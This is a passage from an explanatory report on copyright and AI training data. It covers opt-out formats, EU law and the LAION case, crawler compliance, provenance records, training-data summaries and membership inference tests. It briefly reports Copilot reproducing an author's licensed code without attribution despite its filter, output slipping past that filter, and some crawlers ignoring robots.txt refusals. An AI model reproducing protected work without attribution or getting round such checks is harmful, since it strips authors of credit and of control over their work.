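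### Filters and source references

In 2022 GitHub added a setting to Copilot that blocks suggestions matching public code. Copilot compares each suggestion and some of the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. From 2023 GitHub offered code references, which let users see the suggestion with links to the matching repositories and their licences. Amazon had introduced a similar feature in its coding assistant in 2022.

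Blocking a suggestion avoids copying the code, but the user doesn't learn who wrote it. Showing a reference instead gives her what she needs to keep the notice, or to reject GPL code she can't use, but she has to follow it up herself.

Both can miss copies. A passage may be too short to check or come from a project that isn't on GitHub. Small changes can also defeat a filter that looks for matching text. In October 2022 Tim Davis, who wrote the matrix routine, said that Copilot had produced large parts of his code with the filter switched on and with "no attribution, no LGPL license" (quoted by Xu and colleagues). Katzy and colleagues cite research showing that Copilot's output could get past its filter, and warn that filters can give false confidence.

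Other tools can check code after an assistant has written it. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code. A speaker in OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) used an open source scanning platform to look for similar published code.

Even a correct match can lead to the wrong licence. Of the 2.9 million files that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced to restrictive projects, about a million appeared in The Stack v2 as permissive. If an assistant reproduced one of these files and linked to the copy in an MIT-licensed project, a careful user could include the MIT notice and still break the original author's terms.

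## 2022 to 2026: machine-readable opt-outs and how crawlers treat them

The opt-out from The Stack bound only BigCode, which had offered it voluntarily. EU law gives authors a right of refusal that applies to every commercial developer, but authors generally have to express it in a machine-readable form for work published online. By late 2026, publishers, standards bodies and AI companies had proposed at least half a dozen formats but had not agreed on one.

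### Two exceptions in EU law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online.

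Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 4 covers training generative models. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) calls the question legally uncertain, although Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* observes that EU courts have so far consistently treated training as a form of text and data mining. The EU's Court of Justice is due to interpret the article in a case about press publishers that was still pending in mid-2026.

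On top of copyright law, the AI Act of 2024 requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. A company that ignores them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce this duty since August 2026.

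### LAION v. Kneschke

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models. LAION's datasets contain the web addresses and descriptions of images, not the images themselves. But LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photos from a picture agency's website to check that the photo matched its description. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

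The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It also indicated that the agency's terms counted as machine-readable and did not need to mention text and data mining by name.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the agency's terms. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* reports that the agency's reservation could in principle have protected Kneschke. It failed because the agency had written it in natural language, so LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as on the research exception. The case has since gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

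The two Hamburg courts disagreed about what makes an opt-out machine-readable. Any program can download a page of terms and conditions, and Kyrychenko and colleagues note that the directive mentions such terms among its machine-readable means. LAION argued that such terms were not enough, because a crawler has to find, understand and classify the restriction without mistakes on millions of sites. The appeal court similarly required an opt-out that software could act on.

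That answer may not last, because courts judge a reservation by what software could do when the copying took place, and language models now read terms of use quite well. But a developer would have to run a model on every site's legal pages, and two models might interpret the same clause differently.

### The code of practice and the missing list

The AI Act does not specify which signals a developer must obey. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), signatories have promised that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, the file in which a website gives instructions to crawlers. They have also promised to follow other suitable formats that standards bodies adopt or an EU process identifies.

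Under the copyright chapter, signatories also agree to collect only material they can lawfully access and to reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output. Kyrychenko and colleagues read the chapter as requiring a company that also runs a search engine to let a site refuse training and still appear in search results. They point out that the AI Office checks a company's filtering mainly through documents the company writes, so it relies on trust until someone reports a violation.

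The Commission consulted on the other formats from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. According to CMS, it plans to publish a list of generally agreed formats and update it at least every two years. In mid-2026 it was still trying to get rightsholders and developers to agree. In *Copyright & AI*, a 2 September post on a technology industry site, Wham (2026) urged the Commission not to mandate formats he considered ineffective. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, still lists "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs.

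Data protection law may give robots.txt more force. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that advise AI developers to avoid sites that refuse scraping, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The guidelines concern personal data, so they would protect authors only indirectly.

### What a site can put in robots.txt

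Web developers devised robots.txt in 1994 to keep crawlers out of parts of a site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formally adopted it in 2022. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training sets might now publish a file like this:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/

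User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The GPTBot lines disallow OpenAI's training crawler from the whole site. They don't apply to any other crawler, so the owner has to add an entry for each company and keep up with new ones.

Robots.txt rules also control only who may fetch a page, not what happens to the content afterwards, as Google said in a video described in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). Companies have worked around this by inventing names that a site can list in robots.txt to refuse a particular use. Google-Extended, for example, lets a site refuse the use of its content to train Google's Gemini models without leaving Google Search. However, *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it does not cover the AI answers in Search.

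The name `__usage_ai-training` would do the same for many companies at once. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the proposal to the IETF on 30 October 2026. In the example, which includes Kelley's own sample, the site refuses training on everything except its press kit. Sasson (2026) warns in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing rules don't carry over. Under this proposal, a rule addressed to all crawlers never counts as a training refusal, so site owners have to add the new lines.

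Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the proposal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that by 10 November Anthropic said it was introducing support, OpenAI had promised it "in the coming months" and Google planned it for 2027. Meta had made no commitment. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit such a draft and that it has no official status. But site owners may adopt the proposal whatever the IETF decides, because four such large companies back it.

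`Content-Usage` comes from the IETF's AI Preferences group, which has worked on a standard for nearly two years. A site can put the line in robots.txt or send it with each page. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses that an owner can allow or refuse: training a generative model, feeding a work into one as input, and search. If the owner states no preference, it is treated as "unknown", and the draft lets developers decide what to do. If two statements conflict, the refusal applies. The group has not reached consensus on any of this.

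One provision in the draft resembles copyleft. It would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material, much as distributors of GPL software must pass on the licence. The group has not decided whether to keep the provision.

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, launched a rival format called `Content-Signal` in September 2025. The format has similar categories, and Cloudflare can add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

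### Other formats and conditional permission

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) was designed for Article 4 and is the clearest match for the legal right, but hardly any sites use it. To opt out, a site sends `tdm-reservation: 1` with a page, or puts the same statement in a separate file or in the page's code.

Really Simple Licensing, which a group of mainly American publishers and network companies released in December 2025, also lets a site state terms. A line in robots.txt directs the crawler to a licence file, which lists the permitted uses and any payment due. CC signals, which Creative Commons proposed in 2025, have a similar aim. They would let an owner allow machines to use a work on a condition such as giving credit, which the organisation now calls "conditional access".

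These two schemes are the closest to the GPL because they grant permission with conditions, but they have the same weakness when applied to AI training. If Article 4 already allows the copying because the owner has not validly reserved the right, a developer can ignore the request for credit or payment.

### Refusals attached to an address, a file or a work

Nearly all of these signals describe what may be done with pages at a particular web address. Picture agencies and news organisations often prefer a mark inside the file, because their images appear on many sites. The press technology body IPTC has created a "Data Mining" field for this purpose in the metadata that photo files carry. (Content credentials, a newer kind of signed record, can hold a refusal too.)

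A registry instead keeps refusals in a central database. In 2022 the start-up Spawning began letting artists search LAION's data for their images and register a refusal, but developers had no duty to consult its list. The European Commission is now studying an official registry based on digital fingerprints, which would identify a work from its content wherever a crawler found it. Creative Commons supports an EU registry.

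| Signal | Where it is kept | Does it still work for a copy on another site? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rules, including the shared training opt-out | The site's robots.txt file | No |
| Content-Usage | robots.txt, or sent with the page | No |
| Content-Signal | robots.txt | No |
| TDMRep | A site file, sent with the page, or in the page's code | Only if the copier keeps the code |
| Really Simple Licensing | A licence file on the site | No |
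| IPTC Data Mining field | Inside the image file | Yes, unless software strips the metadata |
| Fingerprint registry | A central database | Yes, if the copy is similar enough to match |

A journalist can block every AI crawler she knows of in her site's robots.txt file and still have her article end up in a training set. If a news aggregator copies the article to its own site, which has no restrictions, a crawler that follows both sites' robots.txt files will skip her site but can download the copy.

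The developer could apply the stricter preference if it noticed that the two texts are the same, but its crawler obeyed her file and never fetched the original, so the developer has nothing to compare the copy with. A signal that forbids only training avoids this problem if the same company also crawls her site for search, because the company then holds both texts. It would still have to link them and apply her refusal to the copy.

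Her legal position depends on how the aggregator got the text. If she licensed it, she could have required the aggregator to publish the same refusal. If the aggregator copied it illegally, a developer may have trouble claiming lawful access, but the developer probably can't tell from the page that the copy is illegal. Article 4 does not specify whether a refusal on her site also covers a copy on another site.

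A journalist whose work is copied is worse off than a programmer whose GPL file ends up in an MIT-licensed project. The incorrect MIT notice gives nobody permission to use the programmer's file. The journalist also keeps her copyright, but an AI developer may be able to rely on an exception that applies unless the developer finds a refusal.

### How many sites refuse, and who made the choice

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of sites in three widely used collections of training data. They found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than anyone else's, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) recounts.

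Large sites restricted crawlers far more often than small ones. Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?* that restrictive rules covered 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but only 3.4% of a random sample. He also cites a survey in which 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

Lawenda then surveyed refusals on ordinary websites. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that had appeared in recent collections by Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large copies of the web. About 3.4 million sites responded. He counted a site as refusing if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, used one of the newer signals or stated a refusal in certain files. To try to find out who had written each refusal, he compared the site's robots.txt file with the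 templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use.

Only 0.70% of the German sites refused training, and the highest rate, in the Czech Republic, was 3.82%. Often the site owners had not chosen to refuse, because platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of Czech refusals and 71% of Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without these defaults, the Czech rate would be about 0.8% and the German rate just under 0.6%, so the defaults account for most of the difference between the two.

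The refusal appeared on 60% to 95% of sites on platforms that refused training by default, but on at most 2.1% of sites where owners had to switch it on. Few people change the setting in either direction, which makes it hard to treat the absence of a refusal as consent. It also gives developers a possible argument against default refusals, since Article 4 refers to a reservation by the rightsholder, and a shop owner may never have known that her site carried one.

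These figures are probably too low, because Common Crawl's lists leave out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda checked 10,000 random domains from the Slovak registry and found that the lists missed about a third of the country's refusals. In that sample, 4.3% of the sites that responded refused training. He also did not count sites that block all crawlers without mentioning AI.

Many opt-outs were narrower than site owners may have realised. Of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, blocked those of only one company. Of these sites that blocked AI crawlers, 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The rest blocked at least one AI company's crawler but left their pages available to that company through Common Crawl's public collection.

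TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.73% of refusals in any country. Fewer than one site in a thousand stated a refusal in its terms of use, the form at issue in the LAION case. The Hamburg ruling therefore affects few websites, though one picture agency can represent many photographers.

All these studies count sites, but many authors don't control one. Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Issues and Mitigations in Data for Training Generative AI*, reviewed 14 earlier studies and found that the lack of control over crawlers was worst for people without technical skills or access to the site that hosts their work. A programmer who puts her code on GitHub cannot edit GitHub's robots.txt. A freelance writer depends on her publisher to opt out, and a photographer depends on every customer who posts her pictures.

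### How often crawlers obey

In a small earlier study, seven AI crawlers visited the researchers' test site. Six belonged to companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, ignored the file.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a much larger test at Duke University. They recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in early 2025 and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site they published three successively stricter versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. On the other sites they left robots.txt unchanged and recorded how often bots checked it.

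Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules in robots.txt, so they complied more often with requests to slow down than with requests to stay out. Bots that collect data for search engine marketing complied most, and ordinary search engine crawlers were among those that complied least. AI companies' data scrapers and assistants fell in between, while crawlers for AI search rarely checked robots.txt at all.

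The data come from one institution over about 40 days, and some of the apparent noncompliance came from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. The data are at least as likely to understate noncompliance, because a scraper that pretends to be an ordinary browser would not appear among the 130 crawlers, and its operator has the most reason to ignore a refusal.

In autumn 2026, ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, monitored more than 50 publishers' properties. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. This ratio doesn't show whether the companies obeyed the file, because a crawler can read it once and then follow it for hundreds of pages. To find out, someone would have to compare the pages the crawlers fetched with the rules in force at the time.

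Even if a company's crawler obeys every opt-out, the company can still train on copies of the same pages obtained from others. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, called the shared opt-out "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. A site's logs record only direct visits, so its owner can't use them to find out who later obtained a copy from a visitor.

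### Should silence count as permission?

Authors who use the GPL need no opt-out, because nobody may distribute their programs without meeting the terms. Article 4 reverses this for text and data mining by letting developers copy a work unless its author opts out. The author has to choose a format for the opt-out, keep it up to date and make sure it appears wherever her work does.

The reversal also changes who is harmed when information gets lost. Code that has lost its GPL header is still under the GPL, but if a website redesign deletes a line from robots.txt, an AI developer may gain the right to copy the site's content. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that in early 2027 Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as refusals, and sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch.

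A GPL notice is probably not a valid reservation either, because it is written in ordinary language and allows people to copy and change the program. A programmer who uses the licence but wants to refuse training in Europe would need to add a separate signal.

The main argument for opt-outs is scale. A model's training set may include pages from millions of sites, and many owners are unknown or would never reply to a request. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, argues that an opt-out spares developers from licensing every item while leaving authors some control. He accepts the trade-off that easier access for developers means less for rightsholders. He also concedes that the system works only if the criteria for a valid refusal are clear, and they were still unclear in late 2026.

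A stronger argument is that refusals can hinder research. Scholars who study the web and non-profits that build open datasets can rarely afford to license what they are refused, while commercial developers can. Longpre and colleagues warned that tighter restrictions could make open training data worse. Lawenda cites a study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Article 3 protects some of this work from refusals in principle, but researchers who rely on Common Crawl still can't get pages that its crawler was told not to collect. Creative Commons wants the EU to broaden the exception and let researchers share the datasets they build.

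Opponents answer that copyright normally requires the user to ask first. Kaufman (2025), in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, argues that training generally needs the author's express consent. He works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Meta has in Biga's conclusion. But his point about burden does not depend on the thousands of existing licensing deals. A developer has to write one policy, while every author has to learn about crawlers.

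Kaufman also cites the argument that a compulsory opt-out appears to conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids countries to make authors complete formalities before they can enjoy their rights. A defender can reply that authors keep their copyright without registering anything, and that opting out only limits an exception to it. That distinction makes little practical difference to an author whose work is copied for training because she did not know about a line in robots.txt. The Commission takes the objection seriously and has made compliance with the treaty one of the aims of its registry study.

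## 2023 to 2026: records of what went into a training set

An author who has refused to let AI developers train on her work can't tell from her site's logs whether a developer later obtained it from someone else. A developer that had recorded everything it collected could tell her. Since 2023, researchers have measured how poor such records are, and standards groups have proposed better formats. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

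### What a useful record holds

Suppose a developer downloads the GPL parser from the earlier example and records this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Repository address and version | Someone else can retrieve the same file |
| Author | Name and year from the header | Shows whom to credit or ask |
| Licence | GPL-2.0-only, found in the header | Gives the terms and the evidence for them |
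| Date | 4 March 2026 | Shows which opt-outs applied at the time |
| Processing | Header removed, two duplicates discarded | Explains why the training text differs from the original |
| Hash | Fingerprints of the file before and after processing | Anyone who has the file can confirm a match |

The hash is especially useful for image datasets such as LAION's, which contain only links. If the picture at an address changes, the hash can still identify the one the developer trained on.

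The record has to survive the same processing that removes licence headers. A developer can keep the records in a separate table and give each item an identifier that stays with it. If software splits a file, each piece keeps the identifier. If deduplication discards two of three copies, the remaining copy takes on the records of all three, so the parser's author is still listed even if her copy is gone.

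*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to whole datasets. Its software generates a "Data Provenance Card", which lists a dataset's sources, creators and licences in a structured format and links to the original documentation. A developer who merges two collections can simply join their cards. Older documents such as Datasheets for Datasets contain fuller explanations, but people have to write and read each one themselves, which is impractical when a model uses hundreds of datasets.

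### An audit of 1,858 datasets

Longpre's team of machine learning and legal experts also audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, which developers use to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, they gathered the licence statements from GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the code published with it. If they found several, they used the strictest terms.

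| Site | No licence given | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The team found licences for many of the unlabelled datasets, which reduced the share without one to 30%. Many of the wrong labels seem to come from people who mistook a code licence for a data licence.

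The last column overstates how often the sites gave a wrong licence, because it includes restricted datasets for which they gave none. Without those, by the team's counts, the labels were too permissive for 9% of datasets on GitHub, 16% on Hugging Face and 2% on Papers with Code. Some of these are debatable, because the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms are a contract and may not bind someone who got the data from a third party.

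Even a correct dataset licence may not cover the works inside. The audit recorded the terms chosen by dataset creators, many of whom had compiled other people's text. Books3, an extreme case, contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, although the rightsholders had given no permission. A Danish rightsholders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023. A useful record therefore needs to include the licence of each work as well as that of the collection.

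### How licence terms disappear between dataset and application

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licence labels from datasets to models, and from models to the GitHub applications that load them. It found conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of 362,424 model-to-application links. Only 3.9% of datasets under ShareAlike and similar terms led to a model with the same kind of licence.

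The 35.5% figure depends on which rules the researchers applied. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, only 3.2% of the same links were in conflict. Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, which the Commission's rules don't cover. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had one of these licences and the application had a permissive one. These combinations may not be violations, because such licences commonly let an application's own code have different terms if the model's terms are included. An application that downloads the model only when it runs may not be distributing the model.

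A 2026 follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 complete chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms lasted through to the application in 95.1% of cases, while ShareAlike and similar terms lasted in 4.7% (739 of 15,678 chains). Only 0.9% of strong copyleft terms, such as those of the GPL, carried over from dataset to model.

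The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, and 1,656 of the applications in the study use it. An application developer who reads only the label won't learn that, of the 21 training datasets the model's makers list, nine have no declared licence and three have ShareAlike terms.

The study counts chains, so a few popular datasets have a large effect on the results. The Wikipedia dataset alone starts 4,849 chains, and both of its copyleft labels survived in only 86 of them. Jewitt and colleagues call the loss of terms "license laundering", which suggests that the terms should have carried over. That is unsettled, because it depends partly on whether a model is a derivative work of its training data. Even a developer who thinks the terms don't apply could tell users what they were.

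*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked whether items labelled with a permissive licence included the licence text and a copyright notice. Both were present in 74.2% of applications on GitHub, but in only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. Of the 58 models linked to datasets that had both, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Applications kept the notice of a properly documented model in 121 of 2,104 cases.

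Platform design probably explains much of the gap. On GitHub, programmers usually put a licence file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face lets them choose a label for the item's description page. A label makes searching easier, but it doesn't give the next user a licence notice to copy.

These studies can trace a dataset only if the model's makers name it. Of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, 7.1% had their training datasets listed in the site's metadata. Makers who list their data may be more or less careful about licences than those who don't, so the results may not apply to the other models.

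### Bills of materials for AI

In April 2024, the SPDX project added profiles for datasets and AI models to its format for software inventories. A file that uses them can list a product's training data and models alongside its ordinary software, which makes it an AI bill of materials. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The dataset fields include origin, collection method, preprocessing and intended use. Only six fields are compulsory for a dataset and five for a model, because the group wanted a format that real projects could fill in.

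SPDX's *Dataset* specification requires each dataset to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one stated with the dataset, and the concluded licence is the one the person compiling the record believes applies. For Books3, the declared licence would be MIT, but a careful person compiling the record would not enter MIT as the concluded licence.

This works well for a dataset with uniform terms, but a web crawl contains millions of works under different terms. A developer could split the crawl into many smaller entries, but that would take a lot of work. SPDX also allows "no assertion" as an answer, so an author may learn nothing about the terms from a record that follows the format.

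CycloneDX, like SPDX, has extended its format to AI, but few developers use either. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to limited awareness, immature tools and the effort of keeping records up to date. In July 2026, *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) still described tools for generating SPDX records as scarce and presented a new one. No tool, however, can retrieve the name of a training dataset that the developer never disclosed. When a large software company tried to document other companies' models, it could fill only 40% of the fields from public web pages and databases.

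In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published separate standards for companies that buy data from one another. A supplier following them documents where a dataset came from, how it was made and what the buyer may do with it. The standards are most useful when a buyer can refuse undocumented data, but that doesn't help an author whose pages a developer has scraped.

### Content credentials and how easily they come off

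A picture, video or sound file can carry a record of how it was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for these records, usually called content credentials. A camera or editing program writes the record in a manifest, which can also name the file's creator. It then adds a hash of the content and digitally signs the manifest. If someone later changes the content, it will no longer match the hash, and any change to the manifest will invalidate the signature.

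Removing the manifest is much easier. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites and image programs discard it when they save a new version. The resulting picture shows no sign that it ever had a credential. A developer who resizes pictures for training will also lose the credentials unless the software copies them into a separate record first.

An invisible watermark or a fingerprint can link a stripped copy to a credential stored elsewhere, but the developer has to look for the link, and heavy editing may prevent a match. A valid signature also proves only who signed the manifest, so someone who copies a photographer's picture and signs it has a valid credential for a work they don't own.

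### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". Developers have to name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources in general terms, identify their crawlers and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Small companies can give a shorter list of domains. Developers don't have to list individual works.

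California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires even less detail. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the collection dates and any cleaning. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed it. A novelist learns almost nothing about her own book from a company's "yes" to the copyright question. The law sets no penalty of its own.

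An EU summary might help some authors learn more about whether their work was used. A journalist may see her newspaper's domain listed but won't know whether the developer kept her article. A programmer who sees github.com learns hardly anything, because millions of projects share that domain. A small blog will probably not be among the top 10% of domains. Authors have a better chance if the summary names a public dataset, because they can then search it.

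The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported grades of mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. AIAL thought most developers were treating the duty as a formality.

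AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now counts 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. If each summary covers one model, about two-thirds of the models had a summary in each count, so the larger number of summaries may reflect a wider search more than better compliance. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AIAL cites a press report that the office is looking into the summaries.

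A better summary would still leave many authors without a remedy. Buick (2025) argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that disclosure only helps people enforce rights they already have. In the EU, an author who hadn't validly opted out before a developer copied her work might find it on a list and still have no claim.

### The trade-secret objection

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI named the main sources of GPT-3's training data in 2020, but for GPT-4 in 2023 it mentioned only publicly available and licensed data. It cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that more detail would make its models easier to copy and help careless or malicious people build powerful ones.

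The commercial argument has some force, because developers spend heavily on learning which sources and filters work best, and a competitor with the full list could skip some of that work. Buick replies that protecting a company from imitation is only occasionally in the public interest. Secrecy can also help the largest developers make preferential deals with owners of valuable data. On safety, he doubts that hiding the training data would stop bad actors as effectively as restricting access to the weights.

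An author also needs to know only whether the training set contains her work, not every detail of how the developer made it. BigCode's "Am I in The Stack" tool let programmers make a similar check. A company with a private dataset could let authors submit a passage or a hash and tell them about any match, without revealing its filters or how much of each source it used. It would have to limit the number of searches, since a competitor could otherwise work out what the dataset contains by submitting millions of works.

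A better objection to publishing everything is that an open copy of a training set would give away the books and personal data inside it, including works the developer had licensed for its own use. Buick also warns that finding an accurate title and author for every item could cost small developers too much. But a crawler already has the address of each page and the time of its visit, so keeping those two fields is much cheaper.

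### Why software inventories had an easier start

Software inventories spread partly because buyers and security teams wanted them, and US cybersecurity guidance and medical-device rules refer to their formats. There is some similar demand for AI records. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who wanted to know a model's licence and training data before using it. But an engineer at a start-up told them that documentation was usually a low priority there.

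Buyers could also check a software inventory against the product. These inventories are often wrong, but if a manufacturer leaves BusyBox off its list, an engineer can unpack the router's firmware and find it. An outsider who suspects that a training summary is incomplete can't unpack a model's weights to find the missing data, and has to test the model's behaviour or get access to the developer's data.

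Companies also have less incentive to keep accurate records of training data than of software components. A software inventory can save a company money by revealing a missing notice before the product ships, but a training record might prove that the company copied thousands of books without permission, after it has paid for the training. Buick cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that many AI companies didn't keep internal records of their training data because they feared creating evidence against themselves.

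Longer public summaries won't solve this problem if the underlying records don't exist. A duty to keep item-level records and show them to a regulator or court would come closer to solving it, and it wouldn't expose the developer's data to competitors. The AI Act already requires many developers to document the provenance of their training data for the AI Office, but it doesn't require a record of every work.

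## 2023 to 2026: tests for whether a model was trained on a work

An author who can't see a developer's records has to look for evidence in the model itself. Most research has focused on statistical tests on single texts, which are too weak to prove much about one book or program. Marks planted in a work and long passages reproduced by the model are much better evidence, but few authors have either.

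### How a membership test works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the tokens that actually follow. To test a text of L tokens, the tester computes the model's average loss:

loss = −(1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)]

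Here p(t₁) is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, which it tends to do with texts it trained on.

But a model also predicts boilerplate well, even if it has never seen that copy. Testers therefore adjust for how predictable the text is anyway, for example by dividing the loss by a reference model's loss on the same text or by the text's size after zlib compression. A method called Min-K% scores only the least probable tokens, which should be hardest to predict in a text the model has not seen.

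Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 0.9 on the GPL parser from the earlier example, and a reference model that never trained on the parser has a loss of 1.5. The ratio is 0.6, so a tester who counts any text with a ratio below 0.7 as training data would count the parser. A higher threshold would catch more of the texts the developer used, but would also wrongly flag more texts the developer didn't use.

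Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. An accuser, however, needs to know how many training texts the test catches when its threshold is strict enough to flag only 1% or 5% of unused texts by mistake.

Even a correct result can be ambiguous. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was not used in training may overlap heavily with the training data, and that a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches it exactly.

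### Why the early results were too good

Researchers reported AUCs of 0.8 and above for early tests on large language models. To measure a test's accuracy, they need some texts that the model trained on and some that it didn't. They rarely knew what was in the training data, so for the second group they often chose texts published after the developer had collected that data. One widely used collection, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as the first group and pages from after 2023 as the second.

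Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that it was possible to tell such groups apart without a model. Their "blind" tests used only the texts and beat the best published results on all eight collections they tried. The table gives the share of training texts identified in four of those collections.

| Collection | Wrongly flagged | Best test using the model | Blind test |
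|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific papers, with unused ones from a single later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION images with captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

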